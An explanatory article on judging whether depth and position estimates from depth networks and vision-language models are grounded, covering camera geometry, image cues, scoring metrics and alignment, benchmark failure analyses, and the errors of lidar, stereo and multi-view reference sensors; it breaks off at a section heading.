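# How to tell whether a multimodal model's depth and position estimates are grounded

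## What spatial outputs are and what it means to ground them

Monocular depth estimation means using a single camera image to estimate how far away the things in it are. Robots, cars and augmented-reality headsets need these distances, and engineers have traditionally got them from extra hardware such as a second camera, a laser scanner or a depth sensor. Researchers began using neural networks for the task in the 2010s. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how early networks trained on indoor rooms failed on street scenes, and vice versa, while recent ones, trained on much larger and more mixed collections, work on a wide range of photographs. General-purpose models that answer questions about pictures now give distances too.

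A *spatial output* is any depth, distance, size, direction or position that a model reports, as a number, a map or a sentence. The output alone does not show whether it depends on the physical scene or only on an image feature that usually accompanies a certain distance.

### Three kinds of system

A *depth network* outputs a depth value for every pixel of an image. *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent example from ByteDance that accepts one image or many. For a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a depth network returns a grid of 307,200 numbers, and the entry for a pixel on a door handle might be 3.2. If the network outputs *metric depth*, this means 3.2 metres. Other networks output *relative depth*, which is right only up to an unknown scale, or an unknown scale and shift. A relative map with a chair at 1 and the wall behind it at 2 fits both a room where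 they are 1 m and 2 m away and one where they are 3 m and 6 m away.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. In *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues show their 2026 model GR3D a picture of some bottles and ask how far apart the leftmost and rightmost are. The reply ends with "The distance is 1.05 meters." The model generates that number as it generates any other word, so there need not be a depth map behind it to inspect. VLMs and depth networks overlap, though. In *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs*, Yu, Qu and colleagues (2026) attached a small depth-predicting component to an open VLM, Qwen3-VL. The combined model, DepthVLM, returns a full depth map as well as text.

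Other VLMs leave the measuring to separate programs. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (Grange and Glantz, 2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, a set of geometric tools. Asked how far a sofa is from a table, the model first calls a detector, which returns a three-dimensional box around each object. A second tool uses the recorded camera positions to place both boxes in one shared coordinate system. A solver then computes the shortest distance between their surfaces, say 1.8 m, and the model reports it. The model handles only the names of the objects, not the arithmetic. *SpatialMem* (2026) describes an agent with comparable tools. One returns the camera's focal length in pixels, and another returns a list of three-dimensional points in metres.

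Finding the source of an error requires knowing which work the model does and which the tools do. Without tools, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.46 out of 1 on absolute distances in indoor scans. It scored 0.74 with the best detector and 0.94 with reference boxes in place of the detector's. Most of the remaining error on this task therefore came from the detector, and little came from how the model used the tools. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the tools, because Grange and Glantz used the reference boxes to pick the clearest frame for each object, while the model without tools got all sixteen frames.

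### Why one image cannot fix metric depth

A camera flattens the world. Every point along a straight line out from the lens lands on the same pixel, as Wu and Chen (2025), in *VGLD*, point out, so the picture keeps the direction to a point and loses the distance. The simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, puts this into one relation:

image height = focal length × object height / depth

Here the focal length and the image height are in pixels, and the object height and the depth are in metres. Three quite different scenes give the same result:

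| Focal length | Object height | Depth | Height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pixels | 1.5 m | 5 m | 300 pixels |
| 1,000 pixels | 3 m | 10 m | 300 pixels |
| 2,000 pixels | 1.5 m | 10 m | 300 pixels |

To calculate depth from the 300 pixels, a model needs both the focal length and the object's real height, and it can't determine either from those 300 pixels.

The focal length and image centre are the camera's *intrinsics*, the numbers that link each pixel to a viewing direction. Developers often know them. *Metric3D* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses them to make photographs from thousands of cameras comparable. One of its two methods rescales the depths in the training data as if a single standard camera had taken every picture. If the standard focal length is 1,000 pixels, an object 10 m away in a photograph taken with a focal length of 2,000 pixels gets the label 5 m,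 and the system doubles the depth that the network predicts for that photograph. The network then doesn't have to learn different depths for pictures that look alike. The intrinsics also convert depth into position, so an error in depth causes an error in position. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 400 pixels to the right of the image centre and 5 m deep lies 2 m to the right of the camera's axis.

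Knowing the camera is not enough to determine an object's size from a picture. If every length in a scene doubles, including the distances to the camera, the ratio of object height to depth stays the same, and so does the picture. A photograph of a well-made doll's house can therefore match one of a real room. For this reason, researchers separate the *structure* of a scene, its relative geometry, from its *scale*, the single factor that turns that geometry into metres. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, give the example of a photograph of a blank wall, which may be 1 m or 5 m away but has the same flatness and orientation in either case.

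When current depth networks fail, the error is usually in scale. Jiang and colleagues ran 11 of them on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes and counted an image as failed when fewer than half of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the measured reference value. The best configuration failed on 7.7% of images. Across all models, 78.8% of the failures had sound structure and were wrong only in scale.

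Real cameras do record one physical cue that the pinhole model omits, which is the blur of whatever lies off the lens's focal plane. *DfD-GS* (2026) uses this blur as a source of metric scale, but only to supplement a learned estimate. According to the paper, models otherwise infer absolute depth in a single image largely from patterns in their training data, such as how big doors are, how cameras usually frame a street, and how deep a kitchen tends to be.

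### The cues in a flat picture

An *image cue* is a feature of the flat picture that usually goes along with depth. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, take a list of eight from research on human vision:

| Cue | Pattern in the picture | What it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | Things on the ground appear higher up, closer to the horizon, the farther away they are | Distance, given the camera's height and tilt |
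| Apparent size | Farther objects look smaller | Distance, given the object's real size and the focal length |
| Linear perspective | Parallel lines converge | Layout of floors, walls and roads |
| Texture density | Surface grain looks finer farther away | Relative distance along a surface |
| Occlusion | Near things hide far ones | Order only, no distance |
| Shading | Surfaces facing the light look brighter | Changes of depth within a surface |
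| Focus blur | Things off the focal plane look soft | Distance from that plane, given the lens settings |
| Aerial perspective | Very distant things look pale and bluish | A rough idea of distance, over kilometres |

Apparent size is the pinhole relation turned round. Position in the image obeys a similar rule, in which the height of the camera above the ground takes the place of the height of the object:

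depth = focal length × camera height / distance of the contact point below the horizon

With a level camera 1.5 m above a flat floor and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object that touches the floor 150 pixels below the horizon is 10 m away. This calculation works for objects of any size and kind, which makes it useful for a network that has to handle unfamiliar objects. But it depends on the floor being flat and on the camera's height, angle and focal length. If the same camera were 3 m above the floor, an object at the same position in the image would be 20 m away.

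Relying on such cues is sensible in ordinary photographs, and people do it too. *When is a disparity not a disparity?*, an article on human vision, argues that the ground and the horizon together supply the scale for everything else in view, because there is nearly always ground beneath us. *Binocular Information Improves the Reliability and Consistency of Pictorial Relief* describes each cue as useful but uncertain, with the visual system combining several to reduce the uncertainty. However, *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects* mentions in passing that pictorial cues such as shadow and perspective give people more information about relative depth than about absolute depth, which is the same split between structure and scale.

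Depth estimates can go wrong when a cue no longer appears with its usual depth. Jiang and colleagues compared photographs of a table with and without objects on it, taken from identical camera positions, and found that adding the objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 networks. Everyday objects seem to help a network estimate the size of a scene, though the texture and shape they add may also have helped. By contrast, in four recordings of poster-covered boards, nearly every network placed the surface too close, typically by a factor of about two. The posters may well have caused this error, because a poster can show large things at any size, but the recordings with and without posters were separate, so comparing them cannot prove it.

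### What "grounded" means

Research on VLMs uses the word "grounding" in two ways. The more common use is about language. Cheng and colleagues define grounding as reliably linking words to regions of the image and connecting that two-dimensional evidence with three-dimensional structure. For example, a model that draws a box around "the leftmost bottle" has grounded the phrase. The other use is about measurement. In this sense, a spatial output is grounded when it agrees with independent measurements of the intended quantity because the model uses evidence of that quantity in the image. This is a working definition, and philosophers have proposed more demanding ones.

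A system can link words to the right regions of an image and still measure badly. One pipeline that Grange and Glantz tested combined a program that finds the named object in the picture with a depth network. In scans of ordinary rooms, some of the depths it used were badly wrong, and the worst by far was 10,187 m.

"Cross-modal" also has two meanings. In work on VLMs, it usually refers to images and text. In the validation of spatial outputs, it means comparing an estimate from a camera with a measurement of the same scene from another kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner. This comparison is useful because a laser scanner measures distance by timing or triangulating light, so its reading does not depend on how large a chair normally is.

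The working definition of "grounded" raises three questions about any system. Does its output agree with an independent measurement? Does the output respond to the right evidence? Does the system use its own internal estimate when it answers?

A natural first check is whether a model's estimates agree with reference measurements, but some agreement is possible without using the image. Yu and colleagues scored a hypothetical model that always answers 2.0 m. On two collections of indoor photographs, its answer was within 25% of the reference for 37% and 38% of the sampled points, because rooms are small. GPT-5.5, the best of the general-purpose VLMs in their comparison, reached about 53% on both collections. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored lower than the constant answer, at 19% and 29%. On street scenes, the constant answer was within 25% of the reference at most 1% of the time.

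It is harder to test whether an estimate rests on evidence from the image. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) asked a range of mostly small open VLMs for the distance in metres between the same two marked regions from up to ten viewpoints. The true distance does not change when the camera moves, so a good model should give a steady answer. Many of the models gave steady answers, but these were often wrong. Bhat and Yamasaki attribute this to answering habits that the image barely affects. A model that misjudged the scale of each scene by a fixed factor would be steady and wrong too, so it helps that they also counted how often a model gave the same few numbers across the whole test.

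The question about internal estimates arises because a system may have good information and not use it in its answer. *DepthEvidence* (2026) notes that training a VLM on its final answers does not directly constrain the depth information in its intermediate states. Models with tools can also leave good information unused. Grange and Glantz's model answered 23% of direction questions without calling a tool. Given reference boxes, the tools alone would have answered every direction question correctly, but the model using them got 80% right.

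The answers to these questions can differ. Suppose a warehouse robot carries a level camera 1.5 m above a flat floor, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and its VLM estimates the distance to crates. The model has learned only to infer distance from how far below the horizon a crate's lower edge appears, as if every crate stood on the floor. For weeks every crate does, and the estimates match a laser rangefinder to within a few centimetres. A crate 5 m away, for example, touches the floor 300 pixels below the horizon, and the model answers 5 m. Then a worker lifts that crate onto a shelf 0.75 m high at the same distance. Its lower edge is now 150 pixels below the horizon, and the model answers 10 m while the laser still reads 5 m. The model's earlier answers were therefore accurate without being based on the right evidence.

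A second model in the same warehouse might judge distance from the size of the crate and give the same answer whether the crate is on the floor or the shelf. If the company then fits a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels without telling anyone, every answer will be half the true distance. That model responds to good evidence but fails on agreement, and a single correction factor would fix it. A third model might represent the correct distance of 5 m in its internal states and still reply "about 2 metres", because that was the most common answer in its training text.

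## Which quantity is meant and how agreement is scored

An engineer checking the warehouse robot's model against a laser rangefinder first has to make sure that both report the same quantity. "Depth" and "distance" each have several meanings, and two correct measurements can differ by a factor of two or more because they follow different definitions.

### Depth, range and distance

In computer vision, *depth* usually means distance along the camera's axis, the line that runs straight out of the lens. *Range* means the straight-line distance from the camera to a point. The two are equal only at the centre of the image, and everywhere else the range is larger:

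range = depth × √(1 + (pixels from the image centre / focal length)²)

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 5 m deep has a range of 5.39 m if it is 400 pixels from the image centre, and 6.25 m, or 25% more than its depth, if it is 750 pixels from the centre. If evaluators compared a perfect model's depths with a sensor's ranges, the model would appear to have large errors near the edges of the image. A flat wall facing the camera has the same depth everywhere, but its range grows towards the edges, so a range map mistaken for a depth map makes the wall appear to bulge towards the camera.

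Some current networks compute both range and depth. Jiang and colleagues describe two, UniDepthV2 and UniK3D, that first predict a range for each pixel and then convert it to depth using the pixel's viewing direction.

Glass creates a different problem, because one pixel can show both the glass and what is behind it. Suppose a glass door is 2 m away and the wall behind it is 5 m away. According to *SeeGroup* (2026), many researchers treat transparent objects as opaque, which makes 2 m the right answer, while others deliberately ignore the glass, which makes it 5 m. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (2025) avoids the choice by asking for a list of depths, one for every change of material along the pixel's line of sight. Strictly, a single pane adds two depths to the list, one where air meets glass and one where glass meets air.

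A whole object has no single depth. The questions in *DepthEvidence* distinguish five: the depth at the object's centre, the mean, the median, the nearest and the farthest. For the nearest and farthest, the benchmark uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the object's pixels, so that a few stray pixels cannot decide the answer. The differences can be large. A table 2 m long that starts 1.5 m from the camera and points straight away from it has a nearest depth of about 1.5 m and a farthest of about 3.5 m.

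For two objects, the main choice is whether to measure between their surfaces or their centres. *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning* (2024) specifies the "minimum distance", and gives 7 cm as the correct answer for a garbage bin and a stool. If both were 30 cm wide, their centres would be 37 cm apart, more than five times as far. Bhat and Yamasaki's simple baseline measures between the centres of two image regions. The question templates in *SD-VLM* (2025), such as "How far away is [A] from [B]?", don't specify the end points. A VLM that answers such a question with 37 cm may have judged the scene correctly and still get no credit.

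Positions also need a frame of reference. In the *camera frame*, coordinates start at the camera and turn with it. In the *world frame*, they stay fixed to the room. Suppose a chair is 3 m ahead of a camera and 1 m to its right. If the camera turns 90 degrees to the right, the chair is 1 m ahead and 3 m to the left. Its depth has dropped from 3 m to 1 m, but its world coordinates and its distance to the table are unchanged. *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from indoor scans with boxes around the objects in world coordinates and converted these to the camera frame, because a single photograph does not show where the room's coordinates start. For driving scenes, *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) has separate questions for the distance between two objects and the distance from an object to "the ego car", the one carrying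 the cameras. The wording does not specify which point on the car to measure from, and the choice between the front bumper and the roof matters for a nearby pedestrian.

### The common scores

Most papers on depth networks report two scores. For one pixel, call the predicted depth p and the reference depth g. The *absolute relative error*, or Rel, is the average error as a fraction of the true depth:

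Rel = average of |p − g| / g

The *δ1 score* (delta one) is the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the reference:

δ1 = share of pixels where p/g and g/p are both below 1.25

Under δ1, a prediction for something 10 m away passes if it lies between 8 m and 12.5 m. Both scores use only the pixels that have a reference value.

Suppose four points are 2, 4, 6 and 8 m deep and a network predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4 m. The predictions are in the right proportions, but each is half the true depth. The error at each point is therefore also half the true depth, so Rel is 0.5. Every true depth is twice the prediction, so no point passes the δ1 threshold and δ1 is 0.

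If the network had doubled every depth instead, δ1 would still be 0, but Rel would be 1. Rel penalizes overestimates more heavily because a predicted depth can be at most 100% too small but has no limit in the other direction. A few large overestimates can therefore dominate the average. δ1 treats halving and doubling alike and limits how much any one pixel can affect the score, but it counts a near miss the same as a huge error.

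δ1 also has a sharp edge. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a prediction with perfect structure gets either full marks or nothing, depending on whether its scale falls inside the permitted band. A network that places everything 24% too far away scores 100%, and one that places everything 26% too far away scores 0. A high δ1 therefore supports the claim that most depths are roughly right. It doesn't show that they are precise enough for a robot to pick up a cup. Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, also used a stricter version with a factor of about 1.03. On average over nine datasets, ten depth networks released up to 2025 had between 30% and 53% of their pixels inside this narrower band, even after a correction that used the reference depths.

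VLMs usually give one number per question, so researchers average over questions instead of pixels. Xi and colleagues asked 1,340 questions about indoor photographs, and each question supplied some measurements of other objects in the picture. Their main score, *mean relative accuracy*, is the share of ten limits on the relative error, from 50% down to 5%, that an answer meets. An answer that is 12% off meets eight of them and scores 0.8. An answer of half the true value scores 0.1, and an answer of double the true value scores 0. They also reported δ1 and the *root mean square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, in metres.

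These scores can rank models differently. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B are both open models from 2025, and the smaller one had the lower RMSE, at 0.74 m against 0.86 m. But the larger one came within a factor of 1.25 of the true value more often, on 32% of questions against 26%, and had the higher mean relative accuracy. This is probably because the larger model made a few very large errors, which RMSE magnifies by squaring them. People came within the same factor on 79% of a sample of 400 of these questions.

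A VLM can also decline to answer. In one example from *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning*, the model replied that nobody could determine the distance between a coffee grinder and a cloth from a flat image. Counting such replies as wrong will give a different average from leaving them out.

### What alignment removes

Networks that output relative depth have no metres to score. Evaluators therefore fit each prediction to the reference before computing Rel or δ1, a step called *alignment*. In *scale alignment*, they multiply every depth in an image by one factor s. Jiang and colleagues set s to the median of g/p over the pixels. In *scale-and-shift alignment*, they replace p with s × p + t and usually choose s and t to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

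minimise the sum of (s × p + t − g)²

The table shows both applied to three predictions for points at 2, 4, 6 and 8 m. The last column gives the correlation with the reference.

| Prediction | Depths in metres | Rel | δ1 | Rel after scale alignment | Rel after scale and shift | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Flattened | 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 | 0.46 | 50% | 0.46 | 0 | 1.00 |
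| Uneven | 2.2, 3.6, 6.6, 7.2 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

A prediction that halves every true depth becomes perfect after scale alignment with s = 2. Alignment is fair when testing whether the network has recovered the structure of the scene, but the aligned score doesn't show whether a robot could use the original output to stop in time.

Scale-and-shift alignment hides even more error. The flattened prediction squeezes 6 m of scene into 1.2 m, but it also gets a perfect score once evaluators may add a constant. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of distortion in their experiments and noted that it can ruin a shape without lowering the score under the matching alignment. A good score after scale-and-shift alignment is therefore weaker evidence than one after scale alignment, because the original output may have had the wrong angles and proportions. Neither score supports a claim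 about accuracy in metres.

Papers differ in whether and how they align predictions before scoring them. *PXDepth* (2026) reports Rel and δ1 after scale-and-shift alignment, which it treats as the standard protocol for relative depth. Liu and colleagues applied this alignment even to networks designed to output metric depth, to compare them with relative-depth networks regardless of scale. *DepthEvidence* scores predictions in metres without any alignment. All three use the symbol δ1, but their numbers measure different things. Wu and colleagues observe that two papers can each report five to seven scores without sharing any, partly because scores with the same name are computed after different alignments.

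The method used to find s can also affect the score. Jiang and colleagues compared five methods and found that they nearly always gave similar results. In one street photograph, however, the reference data contained a few false points very close to the camera. For the same prediction and reference, the median gave an s of 1.04 and 66% of the pixels passed δ1, while another widely used method gave an s of 0.10 and 2% passed.

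### Correlation and limits of agreement

The halved and flattened predictions both correlate perfectly with the reference, while the uneven predictions, which are never more than 10% off, correlate slightly less well. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It ignores the slope and position of that line, so, like scale-and-shift alignment, it doesn't penalize errors in scale or shift. It also rises when the test covers a wider range of distances. A model that is often wrong by a metre may show almost no correlation among objects 2 m to 3 m away, but a very high correlation in a test that mixes tabletops with streets.

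The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman made this argument about medical instruments in 1986. They proposed a replacement, the *limits of agreement*. For each item, subtract one method's reading from the other's. Then calculate:

limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences are roughly bell-shaped, about 95% of them fall between the limits. For example, if a model's distances minus the laser's have a mean of +0.10 m and a standard deviation of 0.20 m, the limits are −0.29 m and +0.49 m. The people who run the warehouse can judge whether that is good enough for the job without knowing any statistics. When errors grow with distance, as they usually do for depth, it makes more sense to take differences between logarithms, which turns the limits into ratios.

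Jiang and colleagues don't calculate limits of agreement, but they report the two ingredients. They keep the factor s from each image's alignment, which other evaluations discard, and describe its logarithm with a *bias* (the average, with the sign set so that positive means the network overestimates depth) and a *dispersion* (the standard deviation). On HAMMER, a collection of close-up tabletop photographs, two networks that had to estimate the camera's focal length themselves had nearly the same mean squared scale error. The formula above shows how different they were:

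| Network | Bias | Dispersion | Approximate 95% limits for predicted / true scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2 | +0.005 | 0.32 | 0.54 to 1.88 |
| UniK3D | +0.223 | 0.24 | 0.78 to 2.00 |

UniK3D mostly overestimates depth. Dividing all its estimates by 1.25 would centre the errors and bring the limits to about 0.62 and 1.60. MoGe-2 is right on average but can be wrong by nearly a factor of two in either direction, so no single correction would help it. These limits apply only to HAMMER, whose 775 photographs come from seven scenes and often look alike.

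### Failures behind a good average

A benchmark average can hide how a network does on individual images. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang and colleagues set out to expose this by testing 11 networks on 4,406 photographs from seven public benchmarks of rooms, streets, buildings and tabletops. They tested seven networks both with and without the camera's true intrinsics, and the other four, which need the intrinsics, only with them, for 18 evaluations in all. An image counts as failed if its δ1, without alignment, is below 50%.

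Average δ1 can hide how often a model fails. MoGe-3 with intrinsics averaged 0.926 on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, and 0.927 on ETH3D, a set of buildings and terrain, but it failed on 0.3% of the KITTI images and 5.5% of the ETH3D images. Many of its KITTI estimates were slightly off, while most of its ETH3D estimates were very good and some were useless. That difference matters when choosing a network for a robot.

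Some of the overall results, with each benchmark weighted equally, were:

| Network | True intrinsics supplied | δ1 | Images failed | δ1 after scale alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-3 | Yes | 0.875 | 7.7% | 0.954 |
| UniK3D | Yes | 0.874 | 9.8% | 0.974 |
| Metric3D-v2 | Yes | 0.739 | 23.1% | 0.978 |
| DepthVLM | Yes | 0.728 | 20.4% | 0.877 |
| Depth Pro | No | 0.543 | 44.0% | 0.950 |

MoGe-3 had the lowest failure rate of the 18 networks, at 7.7%, but its 95% interval runs from 4.4% to 11.3%, so we can't tell from this study which of the leading networks is best. The large differences between most of the networks nearly disappear after scale alignment. Metric3D-v2 predicts structure most accurately but still fails on almost a quarter of the images, mainly because it overestimates depth on two of the benchmarks.

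The 18 evaluations produced 15,085 failures. The 78.8% with intact structure are those in which at least 90% of the pixels passed δ1 after scale alignment. With the ideal scale correction, 98.3% no longer counted as failures. The definition of failure exaggerates this pattern somewhat. A scale error of slightly more than 25% fails an entire image, whereas a structural error has to affect half of the pixels. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without a threshold. If d is ln p − ln g at each pixel and μ is the average of d over the image, then:

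average of d² = μ² + average of (d − μ)²

The first term on the right is the error in scale and the second is the error in structure. For the halved prediction, d is the same everywhere, so the second term is zero. Across the failed images, scale accounted for 93% of the total error, which supports the original finding.

A single known length in the scene would fix most failures of most networks, because the structure in those failures was intact. The exceptions were DepthVLM, where only 17% of failures had intact structure, and DDAD, a set of driving scenes from several cameras, where the share across all networks was 52%.

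The networks also tended to fail on the same images. At least six of the 11 architectures failed on 387 photographs, 90% of which came from nine recorded scenes. When Jiang and colleagues removed these photographs, nine of the 11 networks changed places under Rel, and MA-DepthMap dropped from first to seventh. Under δ1, which limits how much a single bad image can affect the score, only two pairs of adjacent networks swapped places.

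Many of the shared failures were photographs of empty tables in HAMMER. HAMMER also has 371 matched pairs of pictures with and without objects, because a robot arm repeated the camera's path exactly. The failure rate averaged 49% for the empty tables and 30% with objects. The improvement also appeared when Jiang and colleagues looked only at the background that both pictures shared, so the objects had changed the estimated scale of the whole scene.

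However, this doesn't prove that the networks used the objects to measure the scene. Adding objects made all 11 networks predict smaller depths, which helped the ten that had been overestimating but increased the error of MA-DepthMap, which had been underestimating. The networks may have used the objects' sizes, or they may simply predict shorter distances whenever a picture is cluttered. The pairs come from six scenes, and the average error fell in five of them.

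All six authors worked for Antigravity Tech at the camera maker Insta360. They did not check the benchmarks' reference depths. This gap is significant because two benchmarks, HAMMER and DIODE, supply 375 of the 387 shared failures, and a systematic error in either reference would distort the main findings. The protocol follows the MoGe-2 paper's, which may favour that family of networks, and five networks had DDAD in their training data. The authors reproduced the published results of four networks almost exactly, but not those of MoGe-3. On KITTI without intrinsics, they measured a δ1 of 0.553 for MoGe-3, compared with 0.851 in the MoGe-3 paper. MoGe-3's developers confirmed the discrepancy and were investigating it.

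### Bumps, edges and human judgement

Rel and δ1 check each pixel separately and can miss serious errors in shape. If a network reconstructs a flat wall 3 m away with ripples, so that points 3 cm apart alternate between 2.97 m and 3.03 m, Rel is 0.01 and every pixel passes δ1. But the reconstructed surface tilts back and forth more than 60 degrees from the true wall, and a robot placing a sensor flat against it would get the angle wrong. *Evaluation of CNN-based Single-Image Depth Estimation Methods* (2018) observed that standard scores can hardly assess flat surfaces. It proposed fitting planes to walls, floors and tabletops and measuring how flat the predicted surfaces are and which way they face.

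Wu and colleagues measured how widespread such blind spots are. They generated 95 synthetic indoor and outdoor scenes, with the exact depth of every pixel known, and damaged the depth maps in controlled ways. They tilted surfaces, made smooth surfaces bumpy, blurred the edges of objects, changed the focal length, changed the size of the foreground relative to the background, and stretched or flattened the whole scene. They applied each kind of damage at six or more strengths, which gave 5,320 depth maps. They then recorded how fast each score worsened as the damage increased from zero.

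For comparison, human annotators looked at a photograph and a depth map and decided whether the depth map was the true one. An ordinary coloured point cloud can hide bumps because viewers mistake the photograph's texture for shape, so the annotators also saw the bare surface under lights from different directions and with contour lines drawn across it. They judged 315 depth maps.

The standard scores were far less sensitive to bumps than people were. Wu and colleagues scaled all the scores so that human sensitivity was 1 for every kind of damage. On that scale, δ1 had a sensitivity of 0.00 to both fine and coarse bumps, and Rel without alignment had sensitivities of 0.00 and 0.01. The best existing score for detecting bumps, which compares edge positions in the two depth maps, reached only 0.13 and 0.20. People also noticed when a scene had been stretched or flattened, a change that scores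 with scale-and-shift alignment are designed not to penalize.

The comparison is limited for metric depth because none of the six kinds of damage was a uniform change of scale, the error behind most of the failures that Jiang and colleagues found. Human annotators would judge scale poorly anyway, since a scene and a perfect miniature of it look the same. Agreement with people is therefore a reasonable test of structure but of little use for checking distances in metres. Wu and colleagues don't present human judgement as the gold standard.

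They also proposed a new score, RelNormal, which checks whether the angle between pairs of nearby surface patches is right. A weighted combination of RelNormal and several older scores matched the pattern of human sensitivities with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for the best existing score. They chose the weights to maximise similarity on these particular judgements, so it might be lower for new scenes or annotators.

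In a synthetic picture of an iceberg, Rel and the combined score ranked Depth Pro and Metric3D-v2 in opposite orders. Depth Pro got the iceberg's size and the camera's angle to the sea wrong, and its Rel was larger than Metric3D-v2's even after scale alignment. But it reproduced the local shape of the ice better and had the better combined score. Errors in size and camera angle would matter more to a ship's navigator, while errors in local shape would matter more to an artist building a 3D model of the iceberg.

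## How reference sensors measure distance and where they err

Rendering software supplies the exact depth of every pixel in a synthetic scene, but the depths in a photograph of a real place have to be measured with another sensor. Every kind of sensor has errors, and some surfaces make them much larger than the manufacturer's stated figure, though papers often call the measurements ground truth.

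### Timing light

A laser scanner sends out a short pulse of light and times how long the reflection takes to come back. The light travels out and back, so:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

A laser scanner, called *lidar* in research on self-driving cars, measures distance by timing how long light takes to reach a surface and return. For a wall 5 m away, the round trip takes about 33 nanoseconds, and a timing error of 67 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) changes the result by 1 cm. The scanner sweeps its beam across the scene and returns separate points with gaps between them.

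*Time-of-flight cameras* use the same principle to fill a whole image with distances. Direct ones time a pulse, while indirect ones send out light whose brightness rises and falls at a fixed frequency and measure how far the returning wave lags behind. The lag repeats with every full cycle, which at 50 million cycles per second means every 3 m. An object 4 m away therefore gives the same lag as one 1 m away, and manufacturers usually combine several frequencies to tell them apart. All these sensors measure range, so evaluators have to convert the readings before comparing them with depth.

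The calculation assumes that the light bounced once, off the surface that appears in the photograph. Jung, Ruhkamp and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Importance of Accurate Geometry Data for Dense 3D Vision Tasks* that shiny and translucent materials break this assumption and give distances that are too large. Light passes through a drinking glass and returns from the table or wall behind it. If a mirror is 2 m from the scanner and reflects a chair 3 m from the mirror, the reading is 5 m. In the corner of a room, some of the light bounces off both walls before it returns, which also lengthens the path.

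Dark surfaces return so little light that the reading is noisy or missing. At the edge of an object, a single beam can land partly on the object and partly on the background. If a post is 4 m away and the wall behind it is 8 m away, some sensors report a point in the air between them. Taking more readings reduces the noise from a dark surface, but it doesn't help with glass or corners, where every reading is wrong in the same direction.

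### Comparing two views

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts a lot between the two pictures and a distant one shifts little. This shift, in pixels, is the *disparity*, and the distance between the lenses is the *baseline*. For two cameras that point in exactly the same direction:

depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.1 m, the product of the two is 70, and dividing 70 by the disparity gives the distance in metres. A point 2 m away has a disparity of 35 pixels, and a point 10 m away has a disparity of 7 pixels. If the software misplaces the far point's match in the second picture by 0.1 pixel, it calculates 70 / 6.9 and gets 10.14 m instead of 10 m.

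The general rule follows from the slope of the formula. A small error in disparity changes the depth by that error times focal length × baseline / disparity². Substituting focal length × baseline / depth for the disparity gives:

depth error ≈ depth² × matching error / (focal length × baseline)

For this camera the error is about 0.6 cm at 2 m and 14 cm at 10 m, so an object five times as far away has 25 times the error. A baseline of 0.5 m would cut the error at 10 m to about 3 cm, but the two pictures would look less alike, making them harder to match, and more of the scene would be visible to only one lens.

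The formula covers only small matching errors. If a knock turns one lens by 0.05 degrees, every disparity changes by about 0.6 pixels, and a point 10 m away is measured as almost a metre too near or too far. Matching can also fail completely on a blank wall, which has nothing to match, or on a fence, where too many places look the same. On a window or mirror, the software may match the reflection instead of the surface. Near the edges of objects, part of the background is hidden from one lens, so it has no match.

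*Active stereo* cameras project an infrared pattern onto the scene, which gives them something to match on blank walls. *Structured-light* sensors also project a pattern, but they have one camera and compare its picture with the known pattern. The projector takes the place of the second camera, so the same error formula applies. Bright sunlight can hide the pattern, and a dark or transparent surface may not show it.

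### Reconstruction from many photographs

Software can also reconstruct a scene from ordinary photographs taken from different places. *ImLoc* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical procedure, in which the software finds distinctive points in each photograph, matches them across photographs, and triangulates each point from the directions in which it appears. Photographs alone don't determine the scale, however many there are, so someone has to supply a known length or known camera positions. An error of 1% in that length makes every distance in the reconstruction 1% wrong.

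The method assumes that nothing moves between photographs. *ImLoc* reports that many existing programs that estimate depth from several views become unreliable when the lighting changes strongly. Its own system finds matches with a neural network, so a reference made this way could share errors with the depth network it is supposed to check.

A reconstruction can reproduce photographs well and still have the wrong shape. Jung and colleagues trained a *neural radiance field*, a network that learns to draw one scene from new viewpoints, on photographs with known camera positions. Its pictures were convincing, but its depths had a root mean square error of 226 mm. When they added accurate depths to the training data, the error fell below 4 mm, while the pictures scored about the same.

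Combining depth readings from many viewpoints can still leave errors. Jung and colleagues merged depth maps into 3D models with two standard programs, but the models still had errors on transparent objects and plain surfaces because the sensors had made similar errors from every side.

### References for position

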